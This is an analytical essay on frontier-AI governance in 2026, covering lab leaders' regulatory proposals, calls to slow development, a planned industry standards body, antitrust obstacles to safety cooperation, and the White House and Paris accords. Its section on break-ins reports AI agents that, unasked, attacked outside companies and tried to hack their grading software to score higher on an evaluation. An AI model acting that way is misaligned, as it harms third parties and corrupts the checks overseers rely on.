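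Between early June and mid-July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for governing frontier AI. Over the same weeks, the US government intervened twice to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). All three executives wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release and wanted the United States to lead, but they disagreed about who should have the final say.

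In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposed compulsory testing for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could run the tests. The government could block the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

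Altman wanted an international forum, which Axios compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set standards, assess risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access to the technology gives outsiders a reason to join, but it matters less to a rival that trains its own frontier models and doesn't need OpenAI's. Such a rival would care more about losing access to markets, which Axios also lists among the forum's means of pressure.

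Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, gave the most detailed account of how a voluntary body might become a compulsory one. It proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open. At first, developers would voluntarily hand over such models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

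Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed with him in general terms (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Several soon praised the plan in public, including Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Mustafa Suleyman, by then the head of Microsoft's AI division, also endorsed it, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026).

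This was a much warmer reception than Anthropic's invitation had received a month earlier. Hassabis was asking his rivals to support a body that the US government would oversee and that Google would not run. He also wanted independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. His rivals could praise an essay without committing to anything, whereas going to a competitor's meeting on a possible pause might have suggested that they were ready to accept one.

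### The break-ins and the employees' letter

That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into outside companies' systems during tests. In the worst case, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, although nobody had asked them to attack anyone. They also tried to hack the software grading them. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI paused training new models for two weeks. Other developers, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

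On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" automated AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for preparation and not yet for a slower pace.

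Some signatories went further. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

As at Asilomar nine years earlier, people from competing companies had agreed on a text without committing their employers to it. Management did not necessarily oppose the letter. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, and he discussed the necessary tools with the White House. Meta was more divided. On the day some of its employees published the letter, Mark Zuckerberg argued for giving as many people as possible access to "personal superintelligence".

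### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been greatly accelerating the development of new AI since roughly the summer. The other was that the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

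Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not want anyone to stop training models. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Now that models could show such behaviour, he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

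The plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
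3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The September call was more persuasive than the June invitation because Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and the burden that came with it, without waiting for its rivals. Outside evaluators would also give those rivals some way to tell whether Anthropic was keeping its word.

Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. It was unclear how far they would go in imposing new limits, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). A few days later, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company over an alleged agreement to slow down, as Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,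 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk had already expressed similar views. After the break-in, Altman had said that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" itself against new capabilities. On 23 September, he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Hassabis had written in July that progress was outpacing understanding of the technology and that companies were not giving themselves enough time. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

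Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, were far less worried about speed. Both had publicly questioned new AI regulation that summer and argued for open or widely shared AI. Zuckerberg emphasised the danger that a handful of companies and governments would control the technology, and he presented wide access as the protection against it. That is a serious concern, and a slowdown agreed among four companies could make it worse. But both men also had commercial reasons to object. Nvidia sells the chips that developers need to train larger models, and Meta was still trying to catch up with the leaders, which is harder if everyone has to slow down.

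Mistral does not seem to have taken a public position on the September call.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. By then Anthropic had begun working with resident evaluators, and the White House accord signed in late September encouraged other companies to do something similar. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

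Amodei now called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although in June his company had wanted the world to have the option to pause. The two positions are compatible if a pause is only for emergencies, but the change of emphasis makes it harder for rivals to know what they would be agreeing to discuss. A law would at least reduce the need for invitations, because Meta and xAI would have to obey it whether or not they wanted to meet with Anthropic.

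### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

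According to the fullest public account of the plan, 李's Chinese-language report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also decide what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. This could be useful because Google was able to defend its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because nothing in writing set a deadline.

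The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, had advised the Trump White House on AI until June. Others under discussion for senior posts included Arati Prabhakar, formerly President Biden's science adviser, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet contacted everyone on the list. Appointing Barnes could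 create a conflict of interest, because the authority would certify outside evaluators and METR is one.

#### Why the government is not involved

The three companies originally wanted the government to take part, and the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator. 李 reports that the draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. Both accounts may be right, since public opposition from two powerful companies could have weakened support among officials.

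If 李's account is correct, the heads of Meta and Nvidia helped remove the government from a body that neither company was setting up. The result is much weaker than FINRA, which American brokers who deal with the public must join and which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. The AI authority would have no such supervisor, no developer would have to join, and the companies have not said how it would enforce its standards.

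#### Who else would join

李 reports that the authority would not evaluate Meta or most open-weight developers in its first round, though it might do so later if their models became capable enough. The founders had not settled the membership rules. Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia and Mistral have apparently not said publicly whether they would join. Microsoft and xAI are the most likely to join, because Nadella and Musk both praised the plan that inspired the authority, but the version they praised included federal oversight.

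It is also unclear why the founders needed a new body when all three already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. A smaller group can probably move faster, and Meta has a seat on the Forum's board. The Forum also does not certify auditors or judge its members' models. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating another organisation, which does not necessarily solve the problem.

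### Are the leading companies writing rules to suit themselves?

Critics of the 2026 proposals allege regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Some expect the rules to be too heavy for smaller companies, and others expect them to be too light for the leading ones.

Axios observed in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Smaller laboratories were already unhappy that the US government was keeping its testing rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

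The suspicion is strongest over open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and would benefit commercially if governments restricted them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among the critics quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue driving licences in the US. OpenAI's position was not entirely consistent, since it also signed the July letter against premature restrictions on open weights.

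The other critics worry less about start-ups than about letting the leading companies supervise themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to giving him so much power over the remedy. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, so it stood to gain from rules that preserved its lead. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

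Anthropic wants to convene civil society, but some groups that share its fears about AI no longer trust it to act on them. In November, the Center for AI Safety, whose statement on extinction risk from AI Amodei had signed in 2023, joined a public statement against Anthropic. The signatories accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

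The companies have a reasonable answer to the first charge. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and Amodei's proposed compulsory tests would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. Rules like these would apply mainly to the companies proposing them. Amodei also wanted legal protection against political favouritism in decisions to block a model. Kahn (2026) points out in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

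They have a weaker answer to the second charge. Anthropic made a real concession by hosting resident evaluators, but it invited them itself and can presumably ask them to leave. Amodei's proposed law would fix this by making such access compulsory, but the Standards Authority would not, because its founders would set their own standards without government oversight.

Which developers the authority tests depends on where it sets its threshold for a frontier model. If the threshold stays fixed, start-ups and open-weight developers will soon cross it through ordinary progress and face tests that the leaders designed. If it rises with the best models, small companies stay exempt, but so does a freely downloadable model that can do what the most dangerous model could do a few months earlier. Hassabis wanted independent experts and open-source representatives on the board that would set the threshold,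 but the published accounts of the Standards Authority include no guarantee of seats for them.

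## Does competition law keep rivals apart?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell competing products, so competition law applies when they write common rules for one another. The law lets rivals meet but limits what they can agree to. An agreement to hold back dangerous models together might do the most to reduce the risk, but it is also the most likely to be illegal. Fear of the law can therefore explain weak joint promises much better than a company's absence from meetings.

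### What the law forbids and permits

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a developer that slows down on its own does not break it. Courts treat agreements between competitors in two ways, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices or limit output, and do not consider any justification for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition.

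Safety may not count as such a benefit. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials don't.

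In Europe, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and it specifically mentions those that limit production or technical development. If the object of an agreement is anticompetitive, the European Commission does not have to prove any effect. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions: it must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress; give consumers a fair share of the benefit; contain only indispensable restrictions; and leave substantial competition in the market.

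Companies can in principle use this exemption to defend any agreement, whereas an American court that applies the per se rule will not hear a defence. But companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong. The Commission stopped approving agreements in advance in 2004, although it can still give informal guidance on new questions. Constantin (2026) is therefore nearly right to say, in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, that a company wanting a waiver in Europe "has nobody to ask".

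### From sharing a warning to delaying a model

Sharing information about security threats carries the least antitrust risk. If Anthropic warns Google about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, neither company has to charge more or sell less. In 2014, American antitrust officials said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a legal exemption for it. It is unclear how far the exemption covers dangers from AI models themselves. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) sees some merit in the argument that it does, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) says that it does not. Roll Call reports that a long-term renewal of the act has stalled.

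Agreeing on a test method is slightly riskier, but usually defensible if each company decides independently how to respond to the results. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying joint projects are judged under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act does not cover agreements that restrict output. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already released. Felstead suspects that they avoided unreleased models partly because they feared regulators.

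Agreeing on a minimum safeguard goes further, because it restricts how every participant builds or sells its product. Developers might agree, for instance, that all their models must refuse to help make biological weapons. Such a rule is easier to defend if any company can adopt it and companies remain free to do more. It becomes dangerous if the leaders use it to shut out a smaller rival, or if it starts to keep companies from exceeding the minimum.

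In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three companies had met to develop the cleaning technology, and the Commission did not object to their work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. The same engineers had reached both the lawful and the unlawful agreements in the same series of technical meetings.

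Agreeing to delay a model is the riskiest of the four. If developers promise one another not to release a powerful model for sixty days, they are limiting output, whatever their motive. The legal risk depends on the design, as Felstead shows with a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal agreement to pause could be illegal outright.

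An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. Felstead also points out that rivals can rely on a pause only if it includes firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, but these features help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Competition law may partly explain why the Seoul commitments let each developer set its own threshold for stopping. That makes the commitments weak as a joint promise but fairly safe legally. However, the companies had other reasons to want that freedom, and those were enough for them to keep it.

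### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for slower development, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their central claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so made the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic PBC are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act and are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

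The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, describing an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The Associated Press reports that the complaint also cites the letter that employees of several laboratories published in July. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own.

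The weakest part of the case is probably the alleged agreement. Several chief executives said on the same day that they favoured a slower pace, but none of them said publicly how much slower or for how long. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, Bell Atlantic v. Twombly, plaintiffs need facts that point to an agreement, not just similar behaviour. OpenAI later confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which helps the plaintiffs a little, but working together on safety is not the same as agreeing to slow down. The court does not appear to have ruled on this yet.

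### The waiver and the Banks and Schiff bill

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He wanted the government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least allow them to talk by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not need an exemption or a law to start work. Both can be right, since existing law lets developers do a lot of safety work, but they can't jointly agree to limit the pace of development without legal risk. According to Stan, the plaintiffs use both statements against the companies, presenting the request for a waiver as proof that they knew the risk and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. If that argument succeeds, companies will have a reason to discuss safety less openly.

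Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption companies sought as broad, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

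Officials could not have given the companies full protection anyway, because a promise by federal agencies not to sue does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Full protection would take an act of Congress. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already introduced a bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, on 23 July. The House version had nine cosponsors from both parties, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

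The bill's official description mentions only the sharing of risks from frontier models, but the text, in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), also covers agreements to delay or limit a model's training or release. It applies to six kinds of risk:

- theft or misuse of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
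- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that people can no longer properly monitor or shut down;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- weak protection against unauthorised access.

Companies that want to agree on a delay would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval. If somebody sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any purpose other than reducing the risk. That could be hard for a company that is behind its rivals and would benefit commercially if they paused. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a delay that would probably increase the overall risk.

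The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so rivals could lawfully agree to hold back a model without telling the public. Civil society would then find it hard to check whether the rivals had kept to the agreement.

Neither house appears to have passed the bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill at one point in 2026.

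In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting officials trade off competition against safety at all.

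Several of the experts were confident that the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. Felstead is less sure that courts would apply that test, since they might treat a joint pause as a limit on output and condemn it outright. No court seems to have settled the question for AI, so a company that wants certainty would have reason to support the bill even if the experts are right.

### A real barrier or a convenient excuse?

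The best evidence that competition law deters cooperation comes from a case in which the companies badly wanted to cooperate. Chinese developers have been training their models on the answers of American ones, which is called distillation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The Just Security article that quotes his testimony supports the Banks and Schiff bill, and its two authors had advised the bill's sponsors. Meserole also represents companies that would benefit from an exemption. But those companies were losing part of their lead to Chinese competitors, and it is hard to see why they would invent an excuse not to stop that.

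The uncertainty also grew in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against withdrawing them. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026, according to ProMarket, and were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can ask for an official opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

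The law is a much less convincing reason to miss a meeting. All seven developers attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began their joint safety work without a waiver. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). American antitrust law applies to both OpenAI and Meta, so it can't easily explain why OpenAI signed the European code and Meta did not. Kaplan's published objections were about the code itself. xAI has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, where it could share information about threats at fairly low legal risk, but Musk publicly endorsed a slowdown, and the company was sued for it.

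### What difference do the host and the minutes make?

A government that only hosts a meeting gives companies little protection. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. Companies are much safer if a law requires the conduct. Felstead points out that if Congress ordered developers to stop at certain thresholds, obeying would not be a conspiracy. American law also generally protects rivals who jointly ask the government for new rules, and the Buist plaintiffs say they don't object to such requests.

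An independent standards body can reduce the risk if membership is open, it publishes the reasons for its rules, and companies remain free to exceed them. One of the Chamber's experts thought such a body could deal with safety under existing law. However, the American law that limits damages against standards bodies does not give the same protection to the companies that take part in them. The planned Standards Authority would face fairly little legal risk if it certified auditors and chose tests, but much more if its three founders, all leading competitors, used it to agree on release dates without government supervision.

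Published minutes help show that a meeting covered safety and not prices, customers or launch plans. They do not make an illegal agreement legal, and they can give plaintiffs evidence, as the public statements did in Buist. Secrecy is not a reliable defence either, because a court can order guests to testify even if they met under the Chatham House Rule, which bars them from identifying speakers.

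US law already allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. A government official chairs the meetings at which companies draw up an agreement, the Justice Department and the FTC take part, and there must be a full transcript. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims. The federal emergency agency, FEMA, used the procedure in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it to slow AI development would be a considerable stretch, and it would need the support of a president whose administration has accused the companies of trying to shield themselves from competition.

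## Why did Google and Meta sign in Washington and not in Paris in 2026?

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord at the White House. Six weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call, alongside Microsoft and Mistral, which had not signed in Washington. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign the Paris Call. Meta's choice is fairly easy to explain, because Mark Zuckerberg had drafted the White House accord and his company has often avoided promises that a regulator would judge. Google's choice is much harder to explain, because the company had already accepted European supervision that goes further than the Paris Call.

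### The meetings from June to September

The G7 summit that Macron hosted at Evian in June included a meeting on AI. On 4 August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that this meeting was meant to end confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models, and that it led to a new voluntary framework for testing them. In June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to let the government review its models. By attending in August, it moved slightly closer to its rivals' position, though attending did not commit it to the tests.

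In September, King Charles hosted a gathering in Scotland, and on 23 September the UN Security Council discussed AI at a meeting where Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would slow down. The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" also appeared that month. The Paris Call later cited this text, the Evian meeting and the Security Council meeting as groundwork. It did not cite the White House accord, although two of the companies that signed in Paris had signed that accord six weeks earlier.

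### The accord that Zuckerberg drafted

At a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, in late September, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Citing Semafor and Politico, Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that the idea for the accord came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then discussed some principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the executives' next meeting with President Trump. Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's five sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the wording.

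Companies at a convening usually decide whether to sign a text that the host has written, but here a company brought the text to the host. Zuckerberg and Huang were behind the main alternative to a regulator. They were among the chief executives who least wanted one, and had reportedly helped to stall a White House plan for a joint public and private regulator.

The executives agreed the accord over lunch on 29 September. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, were there alongside executives from the six companies that signed. Johnson, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended.

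The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump signed it too, but the duties are all for the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems.
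2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This is close to how large companies check their accounts. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the signatories were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. That is truer of the internal monitoring than of the external audit, since only Anthropic and G42 were known in 2025 to have promised outside compliance reviews. The external audit was therefore a substantial promise for Google, Meta and xAI.

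The promise has large gaps, though. Each company finds its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, but none of the four layers lets one company see another's audit. Some board committees will also be more independent than others. Zuckerberg both runs Meta and chairs its board, so a committee of that board would oversee the work of the board's own chairman.

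The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The president's signature does not exempt those meetings from competition law.

### No penalties, and two readings of the same page

Stan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no timeline. Johnson described it as a voluntary statement of principles that "sets forth expectations". Trump thought existing law would cover what the accord leaves out, telling reporters that "we automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI. Duball points out that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies that could deal with bad actors. The agencies he did name mainly pursue crime and foreign threats, and would have little reason to act if a company hired a lenient auditor.

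The accord leaves open whether Congress should eventually turn the four steps into law. Johnson was not encouraging, saying that technological progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus had been "elusive". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

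That openness made the text easier to sign, because Amodei could hope it would lead to a law while others could hope to avoid one. Amodei, who wanted slower development and compulsory tests, told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, thought the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Zuckerberg also called the accord a start, and said he had wanted one "that the whole industry could come to".

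Two academics at the University of Southern California disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan thought that it balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents, and warned that the consequences would grow as the models improved. Jia's argument is stronger, because the signatories were already policing themselves when those incidents happened.

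### Microsoft's missing signature

Microsoft and Amazon had senior people at the lunch but did not sign, so the accord did not cover the whole industry as Zuckerberg had hoped it would. Signing was not limited to leading developers, since Nvidia also signed.

Nadella may have wanted something stronger. In July he had praised Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body under federal supervision, which the accord does not provide. But this explanation is weakened by the fact that Google, where Hassabis works, signed the accord, as did xAI, although Musk had also praised the plan. Nor was Microsoft avoiding safety promises in general, since it signed the Paris Call in November. Judged only by the safety texts each had signed, Microsoft would have looked less willing than Meta at the end of October and more willing two weeks later, so a company's absence from a single text should not be given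 too much weight.

### Who watches over the accord?

Trump said at the lunch that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He said he would consult the industry and, within days, name somebody to oversee the agreement. Scribner and colleagues also reported that he expected to choose an "AI czar" in three or four days, after speaking to Johnson and to John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate.

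On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Bessent are also members. The name follows an executive order that Trump signed on the day of the lunch. The order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

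Clayton may be the overseer that Trump promised, and the Force may be the committee. *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (Clark, 2026) describes the Force's job as leading American efforts on AI, which is much broader than checking whether six companies have hired auditors. The two jobs could also conflict, because Trump sees AI as a race with China that has no second place, and the officials in charge of winning it would have a reason not to look closely for faults in the American companies' controls.

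### What the Paris Call asks for

Macron's meeting took place on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined by video. The declaration is several times longer than the White House accord and includes duties for governments as well as companies. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

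Its first commitment is to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories want shared technical standards and methods, especially for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They see a role for the international network of government testing institutes. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. This would address a problem with the Seoul commitments, which let each company describe its tests in its own way and so made results hard to compare.

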